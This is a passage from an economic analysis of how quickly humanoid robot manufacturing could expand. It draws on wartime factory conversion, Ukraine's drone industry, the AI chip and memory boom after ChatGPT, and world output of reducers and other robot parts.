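A robot factory should need less time than Ford's bomber plant because a humanoid is much simpler than a bomber, but Ford began with a plane that was already flying. Humanoid makers still disagree about basics such as how many actuators a hand needs, and a company that bought tooling for one hand might have to replace that tooling a year later. It could avoid this by fixing the design early, but it would then risk making a million robots that nobody wanted. Wartime planners faced the same choice. In 1940 Walter Reuther, a union leader,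 proposed that car plants build 500 fighters a day, which would have meant settling on one model. The official history argues that freezing the designs of 1940 on that scale might have been disastrous, because aircraft were improving so fast.

### How much came from new factories

Ford built Willow Run from scratch on the site of a charitable farm camp instead of converting a car plant. It cost $95 million, according to Garin and Rothbaum (2024) in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*. They find that most American war production took place at existing plants that companies converted or expanded, but that meeting the targets for planes, steel, aluminium, synthetic rubber and weapons often required new ones.

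Most of the investment went into new plants. *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (Garin and Rothbaum 2020), an earlier draft of the same research, puts total wartime investment in plant at $20.3 billion, about half the book value of all American manufacturing capital in 1939. New plants accounted for $13.9 billion, of which the government financed $12.3 billion. The 2024 version counts differently and gives $7 billion for new plants that the government owned and private firms ran.

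Aircraft production depended even more on new construction. Twelve pre-war plants made over half of all airframes by weight between 1940 and 1944, but only after large extensions. The industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million at the end of 1943, so more than nine-tenths of it was new to aircraft work. Car companies made more than half of the aircraft engines, and most wartime engines came from new plants. Chrysler's Dodge division ran one of these plants in Chicago, with as much floor space as the whole aircraft engine industry had in January 1941. Chrysler also made tanks in a government-owned plant, according to EBSCO.

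The car industry contributed to aircraft production mainly through managers and engineers who understood mass production, and less through its buildings and machines. This is good evidence that car companies could learn to make robots, but weaker evidence for Todd's assumption that their existing plants would supply most of the capacity.

Car factories might suit robots better than they suited aircraft. In 1940 the air force thought these factories lacked the floor space and headroom to assemble planes without extensive alterations. A humanoid is smaller than a car, so robot assembly should fit easily.

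### Who took the risk

High demand alone did not get the new factories built. In the summer of 1940, seven weeks after Congress had funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers objected to a new limit on profits and feared that the emergency would end and leave them with empty plants.

The government responded by owning the plants itself. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) describes how Wright Aeronautical had a contract for 12,000 aircraft engines but could not expand enough to make them. A loan would have ruined the company if the orders had stopped. Instead, a new government body, the Defense Plant Corporation, was to own the factory and lease it to Wright for a dollar a year. The corporation eventually owned about a third of the plant and equipment built during the war.

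Machine tool makers were even more cautious. They were mostly small firms, and many remembered the sudden cancellation of orders after the First World War. They normally waited for a manufacturer to win a contract and order tools. The corporation therefore placed orders before there was a buyer, paid 30% in advance and promised to pay the rest if no buyer appeared. It placed just under $2 billion in orders, had to store only $23 million worth of tools, and later sold most of those. By one estimate, the scheme saved six months on the production of a four-engine bomber.

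Makers of reducers and roller screws are in a similar position today, because they would have to expand before they knew whether a robot boom would last. A large robot company, or an AI company with enough money, could offer them the same guarantee. The wartime scheme suggests that this guarantee might cost very little if the demand proved real. If the demand did not last, the company would be left with a large stock of gearboxes it did not need.

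By early 1942 Japan had captured 97% of America's rubber supply, and the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry. The Defense Plant Corporation spent $700 million on 51 plants, and synthetic rubber output rose by more than 3,000% between 1941 and 1945. Chemists already knew how to make several kinds of synthetic rubber, but companies had produced little of it because natural rubber was cheap.

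### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after six wartime shocks, including two from the war in Ukraine. The growth multipliers in the table below are theirs. Acceleration is the multiplier after the shock divided by the one before it. The last column shows what yearly humanoid production would be after three years of growth at the post-shock rate, starting from 200,000 a year.

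| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration | Humanoids a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 20 million |
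| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 460,000 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 980,000 |

Denain and Rivière give a headline range of 1.4 to 2.2 for acceleration, which they say covers the most comparable cases. The range excludes the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones.

They then apply the range to humanoids. In their scenario, the world is making 200,000 a year when a demand shock arrives at the end of 2027, and output is doubling every nine months. That is a multiplier of about 2.5. An acceleration of 1.4 raises it to 3.5, and an acceleration of 2.2 raises it to 5.5. After three years, production reaches

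200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million, or 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million,

which they round to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Without any shock, the nine-month doubling time would already give 3.2 million. Much of the growth in the scenario therefore comes from the assumption that humanoid production would keep doubling at that pace anyway.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of cases. It would be about 5 million with the acceleration for drones and over 300 million with the acceleration for rubber, which is not believable in three years. Rubber accelerated so much because its output had hardly been growing before, while humanoid production is already growing fast.

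The growth rate of output after each shock is a safer guide. Only American tank and synthetic rubber output grew more than 3.5-fold a year, and none of the six cases reached 5.5-fold. To exceed 20 million humanoids a year, robot makers would have to increase output faster than the fastest case in the table for three years in a row.

Tank output did grow at a similar pace for that long. The Institute for National Strategic Studies reports that the United States made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, so output grew by an average factor of 4.6 a year. But a 95-fold increase is easier from 309 than from 200,000. The rubber figure is less certain, because a rise of 3,000% over four years averages a factor of only about 2.4 a year. The 4.65 must cover a shorter period or come from different data.

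The lower end of Denain and Rivière's range is therefore more plausible than the upper end. It also overlaps with their estimate of 1.5 to 10 million based on factories and parts.

### Drones and shells in Ukraine

The multiplier for drones is low, but production grew much faster in Ukraine itself. *Industrial scaling*, a web page about the country's drone industry, puts production of small attack drones at a few thousand in 2022, more than 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of manufacturers rose from about ten to roughly 500 over three years. Many early producers were small workshops with no assembly line.

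They could expand this quickly because a small drone consists mostly of motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards that other companies were already making in large numbers. The workshops only had to put them together. Depending on these parts is also a weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that mass production of autonomous drones would need alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives don't exist yet. Humanoids also use cameras and batteries, but they need precision reducers too, and there aren't millions of spare ones for workshops to buy.

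Artillery shells are much simpler than fighter planes, yet their output grew more slowly than fighter output did in the 1940s. The United States and the European Union supplied a war without reorganising their economies for it, and no government stopped car production to make shells. Conditions in a robot boom may be more like these than like those of the 1940s, although robots would probably attract far more private money than shells did.

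### Masks and ventilators

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a sudden shortage of face masks, a very simple product. China raised its output from about 20 million masks a day before the pandemic to more than 100 million by the end of February 2020. Carmakers and electronics companies were among the firms that set up mask lines, some within weeks.

Ventilators took longer. General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator maker, had the first ones ready about a month after they began working together, because Ventec already had a working design. They made 30,000 at a car parts plant in Indiana between April and the end of August 2020. The federal government had agreed to pay $489 million, or about $16,000 each.

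At that pace, the plant would make about 72,000 ventilators in a full year, several times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025. So one converted plant could evidently assemble a complicated machine in such numbers. But ventilators don't have 20 to 40 precision joints, and 72,000 a year is tiny compared with the millions of robots in these forecasts. While the ventilator case is encouraging for a small increase in humanoid production, the wartime engine plants are a better comparison for a hundredfold increase, because their owners had to wait for new machinery.

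### How well the comparison fits robots

Wartime governments had powers that a robot company lacks. The American government banned car production, decided who received steel and promised to buy what the converted factories made. It raised war spending from under 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1944. A carmaker in a robot boom could still sell cars, and its suppliers could still sell to other customers.

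Carmakers might switch anyway for the profit. If a robot cost $30,000 to make and sold for $43,000, the most an employer would pay in the less favourable case above, its maker would earn $13,000, far more than most companies earn on an ordinary car. Carmakers also wouldn't need to wait for their rivals to convert, as they did in 1941, because the first to sell robots would gain the most. A private boom could therefore start faster than wartime mobilisation did. But it would be harder to coordinate, because a hundred companies might all build assembly plants while too few made bearings or screws.

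The wartime economy also had an unusually large supply of unemployed workers. Their number fell from more than 8 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. Robot factories would find it harder to hire in a country with full employment, unless AI had already put many office workers out of work.

AI might help most with problems of organisation. Wartime aircraft plants often missed their targets, and the official history attributes this more to poor management and shortages of materials and labour than to a lack of buildings. An AI that tracked every part and trained each new worker could have prevented some of these delays. It could also have done much of the work of the 900 people who designed Ford's tooling. But if half of the 23 months needed to convert an engine plant went on design, training and coordination, and AI did these five times faster, the conversion would still take about 14 months.

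Factories also improved under pressure without such help. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that wartime aircraft plants became more productive when orders surged, mainly if they were already short of capacity. They improved their methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism. In slides from 2021, Ilzetzki put the gain at 0.2% for each 1% rise in demand. At that rate, a plant whose orders rose by 50% could meet about a fifth of the increase through higher productivity, but would need more workers, machines or hours for the rest.

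## How the chip industry responded to demand after ChatGPT

Wartime factories converted because governments ordered and paid for it. In a more recent case, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly made AI chips far more valuable, and private companies had to work out how to make more of them without state orders. By late 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, was earning about 30 times as much from data centres as it had when ChatGPT came out, though the number of chips it sold had grown much less.

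### Revenue and the number of chips

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $3.62 billion in the quarter to January 2023, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Releases Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2023 Financial Results*. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion. On average, revenue grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

The table shows this revenue alongside estimates of chip sales from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so revenue for "2023" covers February 2023 to January 2024. The chip estimates are for calendar years.

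| Year | Data-centre revenue | Revenue multiplier | AI chips sold | Chip multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15.0 billion | 1.4 | 0.77 million (without January) | – |
| 2023 | $47.5 billion | 3.2 | 1.29 million | 1.7 |
| 2024 | $115.2 billion | 2.4 | 3.84 million | 3.0 |
| 2025 | $193.7 billion | 1.7 | 3.28 million in nine months | 1.25 (on the same months of 2024) |
| 2026, first three quarters | $271.8 billion | 2.1 (on the same quarters of 2025) | – | – |

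In 2023 revenue grew nearly twice as fast as the number of chips sold. In 2024 the number of chips grew faster than revenue, partly because a quarter of them were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch AI prices an H20 at $12,000 and an H100, the main AI chip of the time, at $25,000. If chips continued to sell at the same rate for the rest of 2025, the number sold rose about 5.7-fold in three years, or 1.8-fold a year. Revenue rose 12.9-fold, or 2.3-fold a year.

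The chip counts are less certain than the revenue figures because Epoch AI mostly infers them from revenue and assumed prices. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. An error that large in the 2025 figure would change the yearly multiplier to about 1.6 or 2.0, still below the multiplier for revenue.

Higher prices partly reflected better chips. Over the first nine months of 2025, Nvidia sold 1.25 times as many chips as a year earlier, but by Epoch AI's figures those chips had about 2.9 times the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that across all the large designers, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Robot makers could get a similar benefit, because a humanoid that worked twice as fast would do the work of two older ones with only one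 set of gearboxes.

Nvidia's acceleration was similar to that in Denain and Rivière's wartime cases, which ranged from 1.4 to 2.2. Its data-centre revenue was growing 1.41-fold a year before the boom and grew 3.16-fold in the first year afterwards, an acceleration of 2.2. Using average growth over three years instead gives an acceleration of 1.7. The agreement is encouraging, but revenue exaggerates the increase in factory output during a shortage.

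### Prices before production

Nvidia's profits rose first. Nvidia (2024) reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, rose from 56.9% to 72.7% in the year to January 2024. Its total revenue rose by $33.9 billion, while those costs rose by only $5.0 billion.

At the old margin, goods that cost that much would have brought in about $38.6 billion, but Nvidia received $60.9 billion. By this measure, wider margins account for about two-thirds of the increase in revenue. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the previous year was a poor one. Nvidia (2023) reported a margin of 64.9% for the year before that. With that as the normal level, wider margins account for about two-fifths of the increase.

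The poor year also left the industry with spare factories and parts that it could use to expand. Nvidia's sales of gaming chips had fallen 27%, and its stock of unsold goods had roughly doubled. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, cut its capital spending from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years, then raised it to about $41 billion in 2025. AI chip output rose fivefold during the two years of lower spending, which shows how much an industry can increase production by using its existing plants differently.

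TSMC could give AI companies a larger share of its capacity without waiting for a new factory, because AI processors come off the same production lines as the processors in phones. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity for making processors. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's newest production process than all four combined. The shortages came in two later stages of production, where there were few other customers to take capacity from.

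### Packaging and then memory

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Its processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of ordinary memory chips, stacked and linked by thousands of tiny vertical connections that let data out quickly. The stacks have to sit within millimetres of the processor. Advanced packaging joins them to the processor on a thin base whose wiring is far finer than a circuit board's. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), is used in nearly all high-end AI chips.

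Before 2023 few products needed CoWoS, so TSMC had little capacity for it. TSMC doesn't publish capacity figures, but Epoch AI collected these from industry analysts. The multipliers use the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 |

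A wafer is the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips at once. The number of packaging wafers that a batch of AI chips needs is

wafers = *U* / (*k* × *y*)

where *U* is the number of finished chips, *k* is how many packages fit on a wafer and *y* is the share that work. Newer AI chips are physically larger, so *k* falls and the same capacity yields fewer of them. When Nvidia's Blackwell chips needed a more complicated kind of CoWoS, *y* fell too, until a design change fixed the problem in late 2024. Each failed package also wastes the good processor and memory inside it. A humanoid that fails its final test is less of a loss, since workers can take it apart and reuse the motors.

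The four designers used 98% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025. Their share then dropped to between 83% and 86% as TSMC's new lines opened. The packaging shortage therefore took more than two years after ChatGPT's release to ease, even though TSMC at one point more than doubled its capacity in a year.

By then HBM was running short. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of it and a B300, from 2025, carries 288, so a designer that sold the same number of chips could need 3.6 times as much. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. The four designers took about two-thirds of the supply in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. American export restrictions helped them, because Chinese buyers could no longer get as much.

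New packaging lines let companies build more chips, which then used up the supply of memory. Something similar could easily happen with robots. If makers of strain wave reducers tripled their output, roller screws or hand motors might run short next, and a company that had based its plans on the supply of reducers would get fewer robots than it expected.

### How memory makers converted

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They also make most of the ordinary memory in phones and computers. HBM starts out on the same kind of wafer, so they could shift wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, then add equipment to stack and test the chips. This shift is the part of the chip boom most like a factory conversion.

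Memory makers quickly increased their sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM rose from 30% to 40% of SK Hynix's memory revenue in a single quarter in late 2024. Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion a quarter in early 2025 and nearly doubled over the next two quarters. Epoch AI estimates that the whole HBM market grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Part of that growth came from higher prices, because newer HBM costs more per gigabyte.

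Memory makers achieved much of this growth by diverting capacity from ordinary memory. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so every gigabyte a maker adds for data centres removes about three from the supply for everyone else. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand for almost three decades, to supply its larger customers. A company can convert by dropping the buyers who pay least, even if it keeps making the same product.

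Those buyers then faced shortages and higher prices. TechInsights' *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* calculates that, excluding price rises, the chip market as a whole was growing only 11% a year. The electronics industry that uses the chips was growing slowly. TechInsights attributes the price rises only partly to the shortage and more to lasting changes, such as the end of the steady fall in the cost of computing and the growing power of the largest data-centre companies.

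The 11% figure helps to explain how AI chips could grow so fast. They were a small part of a very large industry and took capacity from the rest. Humanoids are in a similar position relative to cars and machinery, but some of that capacity would be harder to convert. A memory maker that switches to HBM still makes memory, with most of the same machines and engineers. A company that makes reducers for industrial arms might also take a few quarters to start making them for humanoids. The staff of a car plant that has never made reducers would have much more to learn.

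By late 2026 the memory makers were gaining from the shortage at Nvidia's expense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia was paying more for components while honouring prices it had already agreed with customers. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, then recover a little when it raised its prices. Robot makers might similarly earn the high early margins that Todd expects, then lose some of them to whichever suppliers had the scarcest part.

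### Why suppliers hesitate to build

An industry can raise output only so much by converting existing plants before it has to build new ones. A leading-edge chip factory costs roughly $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, so its owner has to guess demand years in advance.

An example with invented earnings shows how much the length of a shortage matters. Suppose a memory factory costs $15 billion, takes three years to build and then runs for seven. It earns $5 billion a year during the shortage and $1 billion a year afterwards. If the shortage ends the day the factory opens, the factory earns $7 billion, less than half of what it cost. To break even, it needs the shortage to last two years after it opens, or five years after the company decides to build. Converting an old line is much less risky because the company can switch it back. This is probably the main reason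 companies converted old lines before they built new factories.

Suppliers were reminded of the risk in the autumn of 2026, when shares in chip companies fell sharply even though Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* reports that investors doubted such heavy spending on AI and data centres could last. Demand had not fallen, and Nvidia still couldn't make enough chips to meet its orders. But a supplier deciding whether to build cares about demand in 2029 or 2030. If its shares have just dropped by a quarter, it also has to sell more of the company to raise the same money.

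TechInsights is more confident, expecting the chip industry to grow 15 to 25% a year through 2035, well above the 6 to 9% that people in the industry are used to. But it also notes that sales of chip-making equipment have been growing slowly. This suggests that chipmakers don't fully believe in another decade of rapid growth, unless equipment makers can't supply more machines.

Nvidia has responded by taking on much of the risk. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Most of the last increase came from multi-year memory contracts. About $203 billion of the October total falls due in the financial year to January 2028 and $118 billion after that. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company might also pay suppliers in advance or help them finance expansion.

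This is close to what the Defense Plant Corporation did for machine tool makers in the 1940s, except that the guarantor is a private company. Nvidia also supports its customers. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, mostly for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. If AI spending collapsed, Nvidia could owe money both to its suppliers and on behalf of its customers.

Few robot companies could make similar commitments. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit in one quarter, while most humanoid makers have small revenues and some have none. Guarantees for reducer factories would cost far less than those for chip factories, but someone would have to offer them early. Nvidia's commitments reached this size almost four years after ChatGPT, once it had the profits to pay for them.

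### Whether general AI could speed up chipmaking

Some people in the chip industry expect that even general AI would make little difference to how fast chip factories expand. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine takes months to assemble and test. ASML relies on specialised suppliers for parts such as mirrors, which craftsmen and machines have to grind and polish slowly, and this would still take time even if AI planned all the work perfectly.

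Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a further obstacle because it usually starts low in a new factory. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Engineers have to run real wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again, which typically takes one to two years. Robots would add little, because machines already move and process the wafers, and people mostly do repairs.

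One person in the chip industry guesses that general AI would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%. After three years, capacity would be only about 10% higher than otherwise. Nobody has good data to test this guess.

AI could have a bigger effect by raising yields, which Epoch AI says are typically 50 to 85% for advanced processors. Raising a yield from 60% to 85% would produce 42% more working chips from the same wafers and machines. AI can't move wafers through the factory much faster, but it might need fewer of them to find what is lowering the yield. If engineers normally need six three-month rounds, and better analysis cut that to three, the factory would reach full output nine months sooner. AI could also design better chips. Since 2024, better chips have contributed more to the growth in computing power than extra chips have.

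AI chip production can also grow faster than total capacity for advanced chips. It grew 1.8-fold a year while the whole industry grew far more slowly, because AI chips took a larger share of capacity. They use 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity, so their share can still grow a lot. The sceptical argument therefore seems right about new factories in the first few years, but too pessimistic about the number of AI chips.

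The chip industry's experience applies only in part to robots. Like a chipmaker, a company that makes reducers must wait for specialised machines, but it can measure a gear minutes after grinding it, while a chip engineer may wait months for a result. AI should therefore help more with learning to make robot parts than with learning to make chips, although testing how long the parts last is still slow.

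### How robots compare

| | AI chips after ChatGPT | Humanoids after a demand shock |
|---|---|---|
| Product and design | A suitable chip already in full production | Designs still changing, especially hands |
| Suppliers | One main manufacturer and three memory makers | Many firms, most of them small |
| Precision | Features measured in billionths of a metre | Gears accurate to thousandths of a millimetre |
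| Cost of a plant | $10–25 billion for a leading-edge factory | Far lower |
| Time to build | Two to four years | Perhaps one to two years |
| Use by customers | About a month for the newest systems | Often months of training and adjustment |

Nvidia had the great advantage of a finished product, the H100, which was already in full production in February 2023. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a 13-fold rise. Its total sales of AI chips rose only 2.7-fold over the same period, because the H100 was replacing older models on the same lines. Judging the industry's growth by H100 sales alone would greatly overestimate it, and it is easy to make the same mistake with a popular new humanoid.

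Nvidia's customers were also ready to use its chips. A few very large companies, which provided more than half of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, already had data centres, people who knew how to run them and software to use. They had Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. This helped Vera Rubin earn nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. Buyers of humanoid robots, by contrast, would include thousands of factories and warehouses with different layouts and tasks. General AI might reduce the training a robot needs in each one, but the employer would still have to adapt the workplace to it.

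Robot parts are less precise than chips, and robot factories are cheaper than chip factories, so more companies could enter the business. No firm controls a step of humanoid production the way ASML controls advanced lithography. But having many suppliers makes coordination harder. Nvidia can negotiate with three memory makers, while a robot company might need dozens of firms to expand at the same time.

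If humanoid production grew from 200,000 a year at the average rate of Nvidia's chip sales, it would reach about 1.1 million a year after three years. At the rate of 2024, the best year for chips, it would reach about 5 million. The lower figure is less than Denain and Rivière expect even without a shock, and it may be too low because Nvidia was expanding production of a more difficult product from a larger base. But to reach 5 million, robot makers would have to match the chip industry's best year three years in a row, starting with less money and a less settled design.

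### Competition for chips

Robots also need computers, so a robot boom could add to the demand for chips. Robots might compete with data centres for memory and for the capacity to make advanced processors. They might also use data centre capacity if some of their computing is done remotely.

Processor supply seems unlikely to limit robot production at first. The world made about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If each robot needs one large processor and a wafer yields 50 of them, 5 million robots would need 100,000 wafers, or 2.6% of that output. About 19 million robots a year would use as many wafers as the four AI designers did in 2025, and 100 million would need about half of the world's 2025 output. Todd's billion would need five times that output, so chips would become a serious limit unless robots used smaller ones.

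Robots probably don't need HBM or CoWoS. Their onboard computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, use ordinary low-power memory, so they avoid the worst bottlenecks. But memory makers have been giving up ordinary memory output to make HBM. The 288 gigabytes of HBM in one B300 take as much wafer area as about 860 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 13 robots with 64 gigabytes each.

Robot makers could usually afford to pay more for chips. If a shortage added $1,000 to the cost of a $30,000 robot, the cost of an hour of its work in the less favourable case above would rise by about $0.42 from $24.50. Makers of cheap phones would drop out of the market long before chip prices rose that much. In a shortage, robot makers would therefore take chips mostly from phone and computer makers, and less from data centres, whose owners can also pay high prices.

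Robots would compete more directly with other uses of AI for chips if they relied on models running in data centres. If a large general model supervised the robots and one data-centre chip could serve ten of them, 5 million robots would need 500,000 chips, or about 11% of Nvidia's yearly sales at the 2025 rate. A hundred million robots would need 10 million chips, more than twice those sales. General AI would also raise demand for the same chips for office work and research. Using a chip to do the work of several well-paid engineers could earn more than using it to direct ten warehouse robots, so robot companies would have a strong reason to use small models that run on the robot.

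Chips seem more likely to raise the cost of making a few million robots a year than to limit how many can be made. Nvidia's revenue from "edge" devices, which include robots, cars, PCs and game consoles, was $8.2 billion in its latest quarter, less than a twelfth of its data-centre revenue. Even a very large increase in its sales to robot makers would be small compared with its current sales to data centres.

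## Counts of the factories and parts that robot production needs

A shortage of gearboxes could stop companies from building robots at all, while a shortage of chips might only make robots more expensive. The factories that now make precision reducers, the type of gearbox robots need, could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but only if humanoid makers were the only buyers. Denain and Rivière started from this figure for their estimate of 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a demand shock.

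### Dividing world output by the parts in one robot

One estimate of robot production starts with a list of the parts in a fairly basic humanoid and roughly how many of each the world makes in a year. If the world makes *Q* of a part and each robot contains *n*, there are enough for *Q* / *n* robots. The part with the lowest result limits how many robots can be made.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. At six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per humanoid, each supply is enough for 500,000 robots. The table shows how many robots could be made with the supply of each scarcer part.

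| Part | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws and lead screws (each) | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

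Denain and Rivière think the ceilings for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output. Most other parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each humanoid had three 2-kilowatt-hour battery packs, one in use and two charging, 10 million humanoids would need 3% of a year's battery output.

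Factories can make a part in large numbers and still make too few of the versions robots need. McKinsey notes that many mass-produced encoders and motion sensors are too slow or too inaccurate to keep a walking robot balanced. It also expects trouble with force and touch sensors. Each force sensor needs careful, mostly manual calibration, and touch sensors come mostly from start-ups that haven't settled on a design. If robots need a good sense of touch, as Brooks and Wang expect, these sensors could become scarce before motors do.

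### How firm the 500,000 ceiling is

The ceiling is probably too high for the near future, because other machines already use many of the same reducers. An industrial arm with six joints needs about six, so the 570,000 arms made in 2025 used roughly 3.4 million. Denain and Rivière expect makers to be building 500,000 robot dogs a year by the end of 2027. Their figures imply four planetary reducers in each, so together the robot dogs would use two-thirds of present output.

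The strain wave figure also looks too high. Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives the Chinese company Leaderdrive about 15% of the world market, or 1.8 million reducers a year if the world makes 12 million. But Leaderdrive sold only 288 million yuan of strain wave reducers and metal components in the first half of 2026, which would put the average price of a reducer at about 320 yuan (under $50). Gasgoo also reports that strain wave reducers make up 30 to 35% of a humanoid's cost. A humanoid with twelve reducers at 320 yuan each would then cost less than 13,000 yuan to make, about a fifth of Unitree's average cost. If the average price were 1,000 yuan instead, world output would be about 3.8 million reducers, enough for only 320,000 humanoids.

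However, designers can replace one type of reducer with another. If all 17 million reducers in Denain and Rivière's count were interchangeable, they would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids with 22 each. A robot on wheels needs no reducers for knees and ankles. Some light joints need none, because the motor can turn them directly, though such motors are too weak for a hip. These changes might double the number of robots that could be built, but they wouldn't raise it to 10 million.

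### What complex hands would add

Complex hands like those of Tesla's Optimus would greatly lower the ceiling on robot production. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in Optimus's body and 50 in its hands, apparently meaning both hands together, while Denain and Rivière count 100 in the hands. If each hand actuator needed its own strain wave reducer, on top of the twelve in a basic humanoid, 12 million reducers a year would be enough for about 190,000 robots on McKinsey's count and 107,000 on Denain and Rivière's. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines might not be able to make them.

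Not every finger needs a reducer, though. Some hands use motors that pull tendons, and the Chinese company BrainCo makes one whose small motors drive the joints directly. Prices also vary widely. *Deutschlands Kerngeschäft steckt in jedem Gelenk* (Deutsche Wirtschafts-Nachrichten, 2026) reports that a hand with 24 joints costs more than $70,000, citing a German study of parts bought in small numbers. People in the Chinese industry told Global Times (2026) that high-end hands there now cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,490). These must be very different products, and a factory that invested in making either could find that robot makers wanted something else.

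Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware*, a summary of the German study, calls flexible hands the biggest current bottleneck. That is probably right for a robot meant to do everything a person can, but robots for the first large markets may need only simple grippers.

### How companies make reducers

In a strain wave reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup. The plug pushes the cup's teeth into those of a surrounding rigid ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for every turn of the joint.

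The teeth of a strain wave reducer have to be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, and its cup must survive being bent millions of times. Manufacturers usually cut the teeth with precision machines, which is slow and needs a lot of capital. To expand production, they have to buy more of these machines and the equipment that checks the gears, then wait while customers test the new output. McKinsey therefore thinks production of strain wave reducers will be harder to expand than production of cycloidal ones, which more industries use and which tolerate slightly larger errors. This is consistent with Denain and Rivière's table, since a part can be fairly plentiful now even if its production is slow to expand.

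The German car supplier Schaeffler presses the metal for its gearboxes into shape under high force instead of cutting it, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). This shortens steps from minutes to seconds, and the company says it cuts manufacturing costs by more than 25% and material by more than 75%. Schaeffler has made over 2 million pressed strain wave gearboxes in the past ten years, using experience from the car industry.

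An example with invented times shows how much this could matter. Suppose a machine takes ten minutes to cut a cup and runs for 6,000 hours a year. It makes 36,000 cups a year, so making 10 million humanoids a year with twelve strain wave reducers each would take more than 3,300 machines. If a press took ten seconds per cup and ran for the same hours, 56 presses could make as many. Other steps would then limit production, but companies would no longer have to wait for thousands of gear-cutting machines. Schaeffler reports that its pressed gears match cut ones in torque and efficiency. Robot makers will also want to know how long the cups last in a joint that works all day.

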